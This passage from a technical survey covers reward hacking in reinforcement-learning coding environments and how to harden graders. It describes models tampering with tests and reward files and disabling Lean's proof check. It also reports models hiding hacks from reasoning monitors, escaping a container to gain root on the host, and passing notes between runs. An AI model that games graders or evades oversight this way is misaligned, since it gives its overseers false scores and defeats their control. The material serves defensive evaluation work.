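where *k* is the number of examples each coder sees, *θ* is the chance that it produces a hack when exactly one example is hacked, and *u* is its chance of solving a task when none is. With five examples and a success rate of one half, hacking grows once *θ* exceeds 10%. Hard tasks make growth more likely, because fewer honest solutions are available to dilute the hacks. The derivation assumes that coders never hack without an example, so it describes copying and not invention.

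Using a separate model to accept or reject each submission blocked most hacks, but the reviewer models that let almost none through also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the submission had passed pytest, so a harness that adds a model reviewer should keep the hackable test verdict out of the reviewer's prompt.

### How training amplifies a rare exploit

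*Steering RL Training* offers a smaller demonstration that anyone can rerun. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, earned reward for solving programming problems from LeetCode, but it could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. In every observed run, it learned to do so without being told to, within about 80 to 100 training steps. It then hacked 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

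*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured the onset of hacking over 325 training runs on similar problems with two loopholes in the grader. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. A model's hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of how soon it reached onset. Some models with a higher starting rate took much longer, and some that hardly hacked at first found the exploit and amplified it quickly. Onset also varied between repeated runs of an identical recipe. Sampling more attempts per problem made onset earlier, as did presenting easy problems before hard ones.

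The more attempts a policy makes at a task, the more likely it is that at least one uses an exploit. If each attempt independently tries a working exploit with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.8%, that is 12% with 16 attempts and 40% with 64, the smallest and largest group sizes in the *SimHack* runs. At a tenth of that rate, about 50 in every 1,000 groups of 64 would still contain an exploit. If no honest attempt in such a group solves the task, GRPO reinforces only the exploit.

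Deng and colleagues doubt that anyone can close every loophole in advance, since environments keep getting more complex. They cite a report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to outpace its ability to fix or filter them. They instead propose predicting the onset of hacking with a simulator that needs little compute, then choosing a training schedule that postpones it. The best schedules they found trained for 96.6% longer before reaching their onset threshold, at which half of all attempts are already hacks. This is useful if the run can end before onset, but it leaves the grader as exploitable as before.

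Another approach is to catch exploits after they happen. *Steering RL Training* compares penalising the attempts that a monitor flags with leaving them out of the update. Either method risks also selecting for exploits the monitor misses. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to hide their hacking from a monitor whose judgement fed into the reward.

Monitors that read the model's reasoning look especially weak. In the Meta and Duke experiments, nothing rewarded concealment, yet the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of confirmed hacks by the Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. However, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 72% of hacking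 episodes included an explicit rationale. That rate would be enough to discover that a grader can be exploited, but not to confirm that each pass is legitimate.

### Effects beyond the score

Learning to fool a grader may cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. The Meta and Duke study took its three exploits from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about the exploits through either prompts or synthetic documents, and reinforcement learning then led the models to use them. They also saw misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe.

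One of Anthropic's remedies was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt invites the hack so that hacking is no longer disobedience. This reduced the spread of misalignment, but the results did not address whether the model kept hacking, and a harness author still has a false score to deal with. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a similar idea. It trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded them on 103 coding problems with wrong test cases and a grader open to early exits and hardcoding. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The control was the same environment with the holes patched, which is the remedy a harness author can supply.

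Anthropic followed this up in August 2026, when Qi and colleagues trained a model on deliberately vulnerable environments. According to the summary in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this training produced agents that attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards. Smaller experiments have had similar results. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models trained on demonstrations of single-turn, low-stakes hacks went on to hack a chess game over many turns. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that models trained to reward-hack were substantially more inclined to please a grader against their developers' wishes. This tendency also rose during a production training run.

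How far the damage spreads is disputed. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that it may stay confined to graded tasks, so that a model which cheats on anything resembling a test remains honest elsewhere. It cites a writer, Nostalgebraist, who uses two models in everyday work and has never seen them try to cheat, although both have many reported benchmark hacks. If this is right, it is mildly good news for ordinary users but does not help a grader, which handles only graded tasks. Good behaviour in daily use would also be weak evidence about what a model will submit to a test harness.

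### What two trackers measure

Two projects published cheating rates for current models in late 2026. *CheatBench*, from the Center for AI Safety, tests agents in ten categories, from mathematics to board games. A typical task makes clear that the agent should do its own work but includes a clue leading to something forbidden, such as a colleague's protein designs. Trying to use it counts as cheating even if the attempt fails. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the ten category rates, including one for flattering the user's opinions.

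Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts an agent as reward hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file another team was using.

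Three models with published rates from both projects show how far the numbers differ. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the Gray Swan figures.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

*CheatBench* rates are probably higher because every task plants a temptation and an attempt alone counts as cheating. Most of the cheating it records is reading reference material, and attacks on the grader's process or reward file are not the main offence in any category. Gray Swan does count scorer tampering, but combines it with the other two kinds of misconduct in a single rate. Neither rate therefore estimates how often a model will submit a malicious `conftest.py`. They are better evidence of which models hold back when they see a shortcut, and both show Opus 5.5 doing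 so far more than the other two models.

### Do newer models make hardening unnecessary?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some results support this. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test, 0.8%. On *CheatBench*, leaving out flattery, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8% and its successor Opus 5.5 about 11%. The argument is that if developers can train models not to cheat, harness authors could spend their time on writing better tasks.

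The trend is less consistent than those figures suggest. Gabor and colleagues found no significant change over time across all the models they tested, although rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They add that a fixed set of problems gets easier for newer models, so hacking may have moved to harder tasks. Phan and colleagues found that two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than several of their successors, partly because they noticed fewer of the planted clues. More capable models also find more of a grader's vulnerabilities.

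Some of the low rates may also occur because models know they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It is unclear how much this matters, since agents on *CheatBench* that said they suspected a test cheated no less than others.

A stronger reply is that models differ widely in how often they cheat, with rates on Gray Swan's test ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%. A benchmark has to grade all of them, and a grader that can be exploited raises scores most for the models that cheat most, so it distorts the ranking as well as the scores. The Meta and Duke researchers saw a version of this when they had models assign tasks to other models based on past results. Several of the assigning models chose the reward-hacking coder more often than the same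 coder without the hacking.

An author also cannot rely on a low cheating rate measured elsewhere. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of *CheatBench* episodes with its developer's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. People who train models outside the large laboratories usually start from open-weight models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists several of these among the worst on Gray Swan's test.

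A low propensity to attack the grader is not enough protection when the verdict feeds back into training, because optimisation reinforces attacks that work. The 0.8% propensity is the rate for a finished model. If that model attacked a grader at this rate on DeepSWE, and every attack worked, its 452 attempts would include three or four false passes. In a training run, the same rate would put at least one exploit in 40% of groups of 64 attempts, and each update would then make the exploit more common. Even after developers have trained the habit out, a later environment that rewards it can bring it back.

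The assumed threat level should therefore depend on how the verdict will be used. In training, it is sensible to assume that the policy will find any exploit it has a realistic chance of sampling, and will keep using it. For a public ranking, the grader has to withstand whichever possible entrant is most prone to cheating. A weaker grader is easiest to justify in a one-off test of a single model with a good record, on tasks it can solve honestly, where someone reads the passing submissions. Agents that can see one another's passing code are riskier than their individual exploit rates suggest. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, copied a small model's `conftest.py`.

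## Choosing where grading runs and what containers leave open

Because a harness author has to assume that the policy will find open routes, the first decision is where to run the checks relative to the submission. They can run in the same process, in the same container, in a fresh container to which the harness applies the submission, in a separate verifier that receives only declared files, or in a virtual machine. The exploits described earlier relied on three mistakes by the grader: following a name the policy controlled, running the policy's code in its own process, and accepting a report the policy could write. Moving the checks prevents only some of these mistakes.

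### Five places to run the checks

Running the submission in the grader's process prevents none of them. The submitted code can read the expected answers in memory, replace the functions that compare them, and write to anything the grader can write to. AgentBench and NetArena ran the policy's text directly in the grader's process, but a harness author can also do this by accident by using pytest or Go's test tool. A harness may start a new container for every attempt and still run the submission and the checks in one process inside it.

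Running the submission as a separate program in the same container keeps it out of the grader's memory if it runs under a weaker account and the grader loads none of the policy's files. The policy may still be able to replace programs that the grader calls by name, or write the reward in advance. Both attacks can work in Harbor's basic arrangement, which runs the verifier in the environment where the policy worked and reads the reward from a file there. The policy can also leave a background process that waits for the test script to appear and then replaces it. Heiner and colleagues, who grade in the policy's container, stop leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and after the grader finishes. They also check the grading program's hash against the released version's.

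Moving only the scorer out of the container may not help much. The evaluation framework Inspect AI runs its scorers on the host, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that a scorer that has to run the policy's code usually does so in the sandbox where the policy worked. The comparison then runs safely on the host but uses values from the unsafe sandbox.

Grading in a fresh container excludes anything the policy did outside its submission. The SWE-bench harness works this way, so a replaced `curl`, a background process or a pre-written reward file stays in the old container. The `conftest.py` hook and the forged log lines still work, because the patch contains the code for both.

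A separate verifier limits what passes from the policy's sandbox to the one used for grading. Harbor (2026) added this option in May, and each task's settings list the paths to copy between the two. Prime Intellect's software stops the policy's container before grading in the separate one, and by default limits the copied files to 32 MiB. How much this improves on a fresh container depends on the list. If the only declared file is a short JSON answer, the grader has no policy-written code to run and hardly any policy-chosen names to follow. If the list includes the whole working folder, a `conftest.py` written by the policy can again run during grading. DeepSWE uses a separate verifier but applies the policy's whole patch there, so in practice it has the weaknesses of a fresh container.

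The narrower handoff does not transfer running processes, and the task must write everything the verifier needs to a declared path. A task whose result is a running web server therefore needs another arrangement.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes the host's kernel harder to attack from inside. Firecracker, for instance, starts a small virtual machine, called a microVM, for each workload. This doesn't prevent the three mistakes, because a virtual machine that holds both the policy's files and the verifier has the same openings as a container that holds both.

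| Where the checks run | Following a name the policy controls | Running policy code in the grader's process | Accepting a report the policy could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | Possible | Always happens | Possible |
| Same container, separate process | Possible | Prevented if the grader loads no policy files and the submission has a weaker account | Possible |
| Fresh container with the submission applied | Prevented for system tools, possible for files in the submission | Possible if a test imports the submission | Prevented for files written before grading, possible for output during it |
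| Separate verifier, declared files only | Possible only through declared files | Possible if a test imports a declared file | Prevented for undeclared files, possible for output during grading |
| Virtual machine | No change | No change | No change |

### Stronger walls with the same rules

Houlamy and colleagues explain the last row by distinguishing the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the rules about what may happen inside it. The `conftest.py` hook, the call-stack search and the replaced C program in polyglot-c-py all run inside the benchmark's environment and use only the access it grants. A microVM would enforce the same boundary more reliably, but these attacks would still work.

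A container puts one boundary around both the grader and the submission. If both run under the same account, the kernel lets the submission write to the reward file, just as it lets the real reward script, because the account has permission to write there. A stronger isolation mechanism around both would not stop the write, since it violates no rule. Similarly, Tymshare's compiler would still have overwritten the billing file if both had been moved to a separate computer.

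Putting the grader and the submission on different sides of the boundary helps, as does restricting what crosses it. SplitBench, the framework by Houlamy and colleagues, does both with ordinary Docker containers, and a microVM could replace Docker without changing the design. So when someone calls a benchmark "isolated", it is useful to ask what it is isolated from.

### An audit of 1,860 tasks

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much this kind of separation achieves. They first audited 1,860 tasks from five collections of command-line tasks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SETA, a large automatically generated set. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each verifier without doing the work. The models could not see the verifiers' source code.

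The verifiers passed 4,848 attempts. A judge model classed 3,632 of these (75%) as hacks and the rest as genuine solutions. The hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the tasks in the audit. The researchers checked the first 49 hacked tasks by hand and found no false positives. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 47 of the 89 tasks were hackable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that version 2.1 revised 28 of the tasks after a community review, so this figure is a little dated.

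Some tasks had several independent holes, so closing one left the others open. One SETA task requires a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions, and the attackers passed it in three ways. They built empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process with the expected command line, and replaced the program that reports the available resolutions.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published the 3,632 attacks as a dataset in *Terminal Wrench*. They stress that the exploits are specific to each task rather than to the harness, which makes them harder to patch. If they are right, a single change to the harness should stop only some of the attacks.

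### Separation followed by repair

Zeng and colleagues separate the verifier automatically. Their software runs a task's reference solution in a throwaway container and compares the files there with the original image. The handoff consists of the files that changed and the paths the tests mention, minus temporary files and installed dependencies. The verifier then runs in a new container built from the original image. The first version of the handoff is deliberately broad and includes the whole working folder, `/app/`.

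A hacker-fixer loop then repairs what remains. The hacker is a model that can read the verifier's source and the handoff list, and it has three attempts per round to pass without solving the task. When it succeeds, a fixer studies the attack and edits the environment, the verifier or the handoff. The edit has to survive three checks:

- A reviewer model looks for repairs that weaken the tests or change what the task asks for.
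- Every recorded honest solution must still pass.
- A new solver, which has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution, must complete the task.

The hacker then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop on Terminal-Bench tasks, at an estimated cost of $1.45 per task, and three stronger models then tested the results on 102 tasks. These attackers worked with no help, with descriptions of published exploits, or with the verifier's source code. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which an attacker gets a passing verdict without solving the task. The table gives this rate as a percentage of attempts, with three attempts per task.

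| Model | State of the tasks | Honest solves | Attack, no help | Attack, published hints | Attack, verifier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Original | 90.5 | 43.5 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| | Separated | 91.2 | 19.9 | 3.9 | 89.9 |
| | Repaired | 92.5 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| | Separated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| | Repaired | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
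| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 83.3 |
| | Separated | 81.4 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 78.4 |
| | Repaired | 79.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 40.2 |

Separation did not lower the honest solve rate, and the repairs kept it within about two points of the original. Separation nearly ended attacks that followed the hints, but it barely hindered attackers who could read the verifier, and GPT-5.6-Sol attacked more successfully after it. On the repaired tasks, these attackers still broke between 59% and 72% of tasks at least once in three tries.

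Zeng and colleagues selected 102 tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the rates show how treatment affects vulnerable tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

### Why the hints stopped working

Four of the eight hints came from a disclosure by the BenchJack team and four from a report to Harbor's developers. They describe replacing the download tool, the package installers, Python or the shell; leaving a background process to swap the test script; and injecting a library into the verifier's programs. All eight depend on tools or processes in the policy's container, which the grader never uses once the verifier starts from a clean image.

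After separation, attackers with hints did worse than attackers without any, probably because the hints led them to target tools that no longer mattered. Testing a separated grader only with published exploits would therefore make it look much more secure than it is.

An attacker who reads the verifier can see what it opens and checks, and can focus on the files that are supposed to cross into its container. Those files leave two kinds of weakness, the first of which is code that gains authority when it enters the container. On SETA tasks, submitted programs called the verifier's own function for computing answers, replaced its interpreter, or took over a command it used for cleanup, all inside the separate container.

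The second kind of weakness is a check that accepts a wrong answer. In the audit, one attacker satisfied a text search by putting a required system setting in a comment. Another, asked to repair a script that copies disk images, made it create a second name for the same file instead, and the verifier accepted this because the contents matched. These submissions used no authority beyond the right to hand in an answer, so neither isolation nor capabilities would stop them. Opus 5's 96.1% includes both kinds of weakness, and Zeng and colleagues do not give separate rates, so the figure is not the share of attempts in which authority leaked.

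Assuming access to the verifier's source is realistic for a public benchmark, because anyone can download the tests. In training, a policy may not need the source, because it can learn from the reward which attempts worked.

Removing parts of the procedure shows what each contributes. These figures are for Opus 5:

| Procedure | Honest solves | Attack, published hints | Attack, verifier source |
|---|---|---|---|
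| Full | 91.2 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| No separation | 91.2 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Handoff list fixed after separation | 93.8 | 14.1 | 86.6 |
| Hacker cannot read the verifier | 93.8 | 15.7 | 91.2 |
| No checks on repairs | 71.2 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

The second row matters most to anyone who hopes to patch a shared container. After fifteen rounds of repair without separation, the published exploits still worked in 82% of attempts. BenchJack's patching likewise left Terminal-Bench exploitable. The handoff list also matters, because a verifier in its own container can still receive far too much.

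Narrowing the list can also make honest solutions fail. In a task to write an image classifier, the fixer cut the handoff from all of `/app/` to the expected outputs. All 11 recorded solutions still passed, but a new solver's correct solution failed because its launcher depended on a second file that was no longer on the list. The fixer added the file and kept its other repairs.

### The Astropy task

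One of the 102 tasks asks the policy to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python astronomy library. After automatic separation, the tests ran in a fresh container, but the handoff still included all of `/app/`, so the policy could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer limited the handoff to the buggy file and added regression tests that belonged to the verifier.

That solved the problem of submitted test files. The remaining attacks came through the one file that had to cross:

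1. The submitted module replaced NumPy's comparison function, which the tests used, with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function.
2. The module looked up the code that was calling it and overwrote the new function. The fixer moved the comparisons into the body of the tests.
3. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or ended the process early. The fixer added independent checks of correctness and required every test to finish.

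Zeng and colleagues present this as evidence for searching repeatedly, and it is good evidence. A version repaired only once, using attacks collected in advance, kept NumPy's comparison function. Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts but failed in all three against the version from the full loop. Three attempts are not many, though, since an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

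The sequence also shows why leaving the submission in the test process is a problem. Each repair protected one object that the module could reach, and the next attack used another. The container boundary was correctly placed throughout, but it did not affect any of the numbered attacks.

KernelBench, where the policy writes fast code for graphics processors, has the same difficulty because the verifier has to run the submission to time it. Zeng and colleagues added a timer in a separate process from the start. This separation cut Opus 5's success rate without help from 93.1% to 3.1%. With access to the verifier's source, however, the model still succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, and in 81.1% after repair. In one task, the submission overwrote the saved reference results, then read them, then modified the reference program. The fixer stopped this by running the submission under an unprivileged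 account and protecting the reference files.

### Six isolation mechanisms compared

BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' framework for tracing the policy's influence through a graph, starts from observed exploits and examines which isolation measures would have stopped them.

Its model divides an evaluation into setup, the policy's work, the handoff, the computation of the outcome, the collection of the reward, and the release of logs or feedback. Seven conditions, which the researchers call integrity dimensions, have to hold along the way:

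- *Observation:* the policy cannot see protected material such as hidden answers.
- *Authority:* the policy cannot control anything that belongs to the grader.
- *Handoff:* only declared files reach the grader.
- *Reward provenance:* the score comes from the grader's own output.
- *Failure handling:* the grader fails closed.
- *Release and reset:* logs, feedback and leftovers do not carry protected or stale material into later attempts.
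- *Semantic adequacy:* a pass means what the benchmark's designers intended.

The first six are structural, and the researchers wrote them in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. A program called TLC can then check every state of the small model for violations. The seventh depends on meaning, so the model only records it for a reviewer to judge.

Zheng and colleagues drew on more than 31,000 public runs of Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, which tests office assistants in simulated workspaces. They kept runs with a fixed version of the task and complete records. Three annotators reviewed each of the resulting 456 runs, 383 of them from Terminal-Bench 3, and found 419 separate episodes of reward hacking across 314 runs (69%). The researchers treat this as confirming the scale of the problem, but the 69% is weak evidence of how often policies hack unprompted, because the collection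 is a tiny, selected part of the public runs and includes exploits that somebody had asked a model to attempt.

The exploits themselves are more useful. For the 178 task packages with at least one confirmed exploit, the researchers asked whether each of six mechanisms, used alone, would have blocked the recorded route. They counted a package as protected on a condition only if the mechanism removed every episode that violated that condition.

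| Mechanism used alone | Effect on exposed packages |
|---|---|
| Separate verifier | Removes 82–95% of exposure on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding the verifier's files until grading | Achieves most of the separate verifier's effect on observation |
| Read-only task files | Removes a third of exposure on authority |
| Unprivileged account for the policy | Removes about half of exposure on observation and authority |
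| Limits on system calls and root's special powers | Removes 2% |
| Blocked network access | Removes 2% |

The separate verifier was also the only mechanism that affected release and reset. None of the six mechanisms affected failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the grader interprets a result, not on who can reach it. Even using all six together would therefore not prevent some kinds of exploit, and failures of semantic adequacy were one of the two most common kinds on Terminal-Bench 3.

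Failure handling is easy to fix in code. Many of the episodes were chains, in which one violation led to another. In 21 recorded links, control over the grader's files led to a failure that the grader counted as a pass, and in 13 more, an undeclared file crossing the boundary led to the same result. A grader that failed closed would have broken each of those chains at the last step.

Separation is very good at stopping known exploits of a shared container but much less good at stopping attackers who look for new ones. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 82–95% comes from checking a fixed list of past exploits, which could not adapt to the new arrangement. In Zeng and colleagues' study, attackers who could read the verifier still succeeded because they could respond to it. The hints in that study were also a fixed list, and separation reduced the success of attackers who had them by 81–96%, depending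 on the model. The two ranges are only roughly comparable because they have different denominators.

### A proof that switched off the check

The Lean case shows how an exploit can survive a separate verifier that works as its author intended. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, and it accepts a theorem only if the submitted term is a proof of it.

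Zheng and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench 3 task in which the policy had to complete a proof. In the proof's source file, which it was supposed to edit, the policy turned on `debug.skipKernelTC`, a debugging option that skips the kernel's check, and then offered a term that did not prove the theorem. The separate verifier applied the patch to a clean copy and rebuilt the project from scratch. The build succeeded because the kernel check that would have rejected the term never ran, and the policy received the full reward of 1.00.

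The same policy had earlier tried to alter the project's build cache. That change never reached the verifier, because the cache was not part of the declared patch and did not need to pass to the verifier. Separation could not keep out the change to the source file, because the verifier had to receive that file.

The grader wrongly took a successful build to mean that the kernel had approved the proof, even though the submission controlled whether the kernel checked it. This is close to a confused deputy in the strict sense, because the policy could not certify its own proof but could put an instruction in a permitted file, which the trusted build then followed. The analogy with Hardy's compiler is loose, though, because no file permission was involved.

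Rejecting any patch that mentions the option would stop this submission. Zheng and colleagues consider that a fix for one symptom, because it leaves open what else in a source file may affect the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a better fix, a tool called comparator that builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it in a plain data format. Outside the sandbox, where none of the submitted code can run, comparator validates the format, replays the proof through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted statement of the problem.

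The sandbox remains, but the file that leaves it can no longer carry instructions for the checker. We still have to trust the sandbox, the kernel, comparator itself and the person who wrote the trusted statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends this level of care only for high-risk uses such as proof competitions with large prizes. It also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and a training reward seems to me an incentive comparable to a prize.

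Source code for an ordinary program has no such export, because the grader has to run it. In another task in the same collection, the policy had to write a program that plans movements for a two-legged robot, and only that program could pass to the verifier. When the verifier ran it, the program rewrote the verifier's description of the robot so that the robot's limbs weighed almost nothing, and nearly any movement then satisfied the physics checks. The policy never touched the description while it was working, but the verifier changed its own trusted file on the policy's behalf by running the program. A read-only copy of the file would have prevented this.

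### What isolation protects

Isolation is still necessary because it protects the host, which sometimes matters more than the score. Houlamy and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents in internal security evaluations used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to act outside a container and gain root access to the host. Rules about files and accounts inside the container give no protection against a policy that can do this. Among the choices of grading environment, only a microVM or a promptly patched kernel addresses that threat.

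The sandbox's software can let a policy bypass file permissions. In a SkillsBench task about the game Civilization VI, the policy ran under an unprivileged account and could not write to the root-owned output folder. Zheng and colleagues report that it found the sandbox provider's control program accepting requests inside the container without requiring a password, and used it to place a file in the folder. The verifier rejected the file for another reason, so the score stayed at zero. The task's files don't mention the control program, so the task's author could not have found it by reading them. Task authors should list the services reachable inside a running container as well as the files in it.

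Giving each attempt a new environment also prevents it from leaving files or processes that affect the next, which matters when a training run compares many attempts at the same task. Attempts can still affect each other through shared services. In the OpenAI evaluations, agents had earlier used a package server's shared login to build a message board and pass notes between runs.

Finally, isolation can keep answers away from the policy while it works. Hiding the test files until grading mostly achieves this, and a separate verifier is more thorough because the files are never in the policy's container. The protection ends once submitted code runs alongside those files. It also fails if the answers are public and the network is open. In a Terminal-Bench 3 task on matching customer records, the policy downloaded the hidden labels from the benchmark's public repository and copied its groups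 from them. The verifier was separate and the policy submitted the permitted output file, so the submission passed.

For most programming tasks, the sensible default is a separate verifier with the shortest handoff list that still accepts honest solutions. A virtual machine is worth the extra overhead if the policy might attack the kernel or if the host holds anything valuable. With either one, the designer still has to choose which account the submitted program runs under inside the verifier. The robot planner could rewrite its physics because the account it ran under had permission to do so.

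## Running submitted code under a restricted account

A restricted account would have stopped the robot planner from editing the verifier's description of the robot. In the usual compromise, the grader and the submission share an environment, but the grader runs the submitted program under an account with few privileges. That environment may be the container in which the policy worked or a fresh verifier. The restriction is much more reliable in a fresh verifier, because a policy that had root privileges in the old container may have replaced the tools that enforce the restriction.

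### The procedure

The order matters, since most steps rely on the earlier ones:

1. Stop every process the policy left running, and delete any reward file that already exists.
2. Give root ownership of the tests, the test tools and the grading scripts, and let nobody else write to them. Do the same for the folders that hold them, because on Unix the right to delete or replace a file comes from its folder.
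3. Let only root read the expected answers or enter the folder that will hold the reward.
4. Cut off the network.
5. Build the submission as a restricted user, then run it as one, with limits on time, memory, output and the number of processes.
6. Kill everything the restricted user still has running, and only then compute the reward.
7. Record a failure if any step crashed, ran out of time or returned something malformed.

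The list includes building because build tools run the submission's own scripts. *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds each program from the policy's sources and ignores any binary in the workspace. Using separate restricted accounts for building and running is worthwhile because a single account would own the compiled files and could still replace them between tests, as in the polyglot-c-py task.

Programs under test rarely need a network, and the grader can usually fetch dependencies beforehand. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training teams of agents in 147 environments. After they removed the future commits from one collection's Git histories, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. The agents did this while working on the task, but a submitted program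 with a network connection could look up answers in the same way.

Zarov and colleagues enforce network rules through a proxy and a network policy outside the sandbox, so even root inside the sandbox cannot change them. When a sandbox moves to stricter rules, the proxy first closes every connection opened under the old ones. A grader that uses a model needs some network access, which Heiner and colleagues limit to the address that serves the model.

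A program run under a restricted account can still inherit access from the script that starts it. Harbor's Reward Kit documentation tells authors to pass the API keys for model judges through the verifier's environment variables. Any program the test script starts inherits those variables unless the script clears them. It also inherits any files the script has left open.

Harbor's *Core Concepts* describes a separate setting, `agent.user`, for the account the policy works under. If the grader uses the policy's own container, the task needs to restrict this account too, because dropping privileges at grading time doesn't restore tools the policy has already replaced.

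### How the kernel applies the restriction

Each Unix process has a user ID and a set of groups, and each file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the process's user ID and groups against the file's permissions, although root can bypass most of these checks. A grader running as root starts a child process, which drops its groups, switches to a restricted user ID, and then loads the submission. The child has to drop its groups first because it needs root privileges to change them.

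The submission could regain privileges through a program such as `sudo`, which runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. Linux's `no_new_privs` flag prevents this. A separate account also protects the harness's memory, because the kernel normally lets an unprivileged process inspect only the same user's processes.

A restricted account does not protect a test that imports the submission, because both then run in the same process under the same account. It protects only what stays outside that process, such as the reward file and the answers to later tests.

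A read-only mount attaches a folder so that nobody can write to it, not even root, unless root can change mounts. To keep one check from affecting the next, Harbor's Reward Kit can mount the policy's workspace read-only and send all writes to a temporary layer, which it discards after each check. This requires the verifier's sandbox to allow mounts, and Harbor advises authors never to give the policy's environment that permission.

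System-call filters work at a lower level, restricting the requests a program must make to the kernel to use anything outside its own memory. On Linux, a process can use a feature called seccomp to install a filter that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, so it can forbid network sockets or new processes. But a program passes a file name as a memory address, which the filter cannot follow, so it can't allow one file and block another. This may be one reason such limits did so little in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of isolation mechanisms.

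Landlock can make that distinction. A process gives the kernel a list of the folders and TCP ports it still needs, with the operations it needs on each, and the kernel blocks everything else in those categories. The restriction also covers any child processes it then starts, and none of these processes can lift it. Landlock needs no root privileges, so a grader that cannot create accounts or mounts can still use it. Ordinary file permissions still apply, because Landlock only removes rights. Files that were already open stay usable, so the launcher has to close them first.

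### Designs in use

Programming contests have the easiest version of the problem, because a typical entry reads its input from one stream and prints its answer to another. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Mareš's survey recommends separating the trusted components from the submissions, sandboxing the submitted code, and connecting the two through a narrow, well-defined interface. One attack in the survey is a submission that fills the disk. A grader with no disk space may be unable to record a failure, so resource limits protect the verdict as well as the machine. The contest design suits tasks that ask for a command-line program better than tasks that ask for a library, because a library's tests have to call its functions directly.

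METR's Task Standard, a format for packaging agent tasks, runs the scoring code in the same container as the policy but under a different Unix user. Sharing the container lets the scorer directly examine the machine's final state, including running services. Houlamy and colleagues judge that this design leaves each task's author at least partly responsible for preventing forged results, and that it does not prevent test cases from interfering with each other or output from attacking the scorer.

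Harbor's developers proposed something more systematic in October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's verifiers. Their proposal, RFC 0003, adds a Worker to Reward Kit that runs submitted code as an unprivileged user inside the verifier's container. Terminal-Bench began to adopt it in November. Houlamy and colleagues, whose SplitBench is a rival design, point out several limits:

- The expected answers stay in the container that runs the submission, so their secrecy depends on file permissions, the task's image and the kernel.
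- Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and what to believe from it.
- All the test cases of a task share one container.
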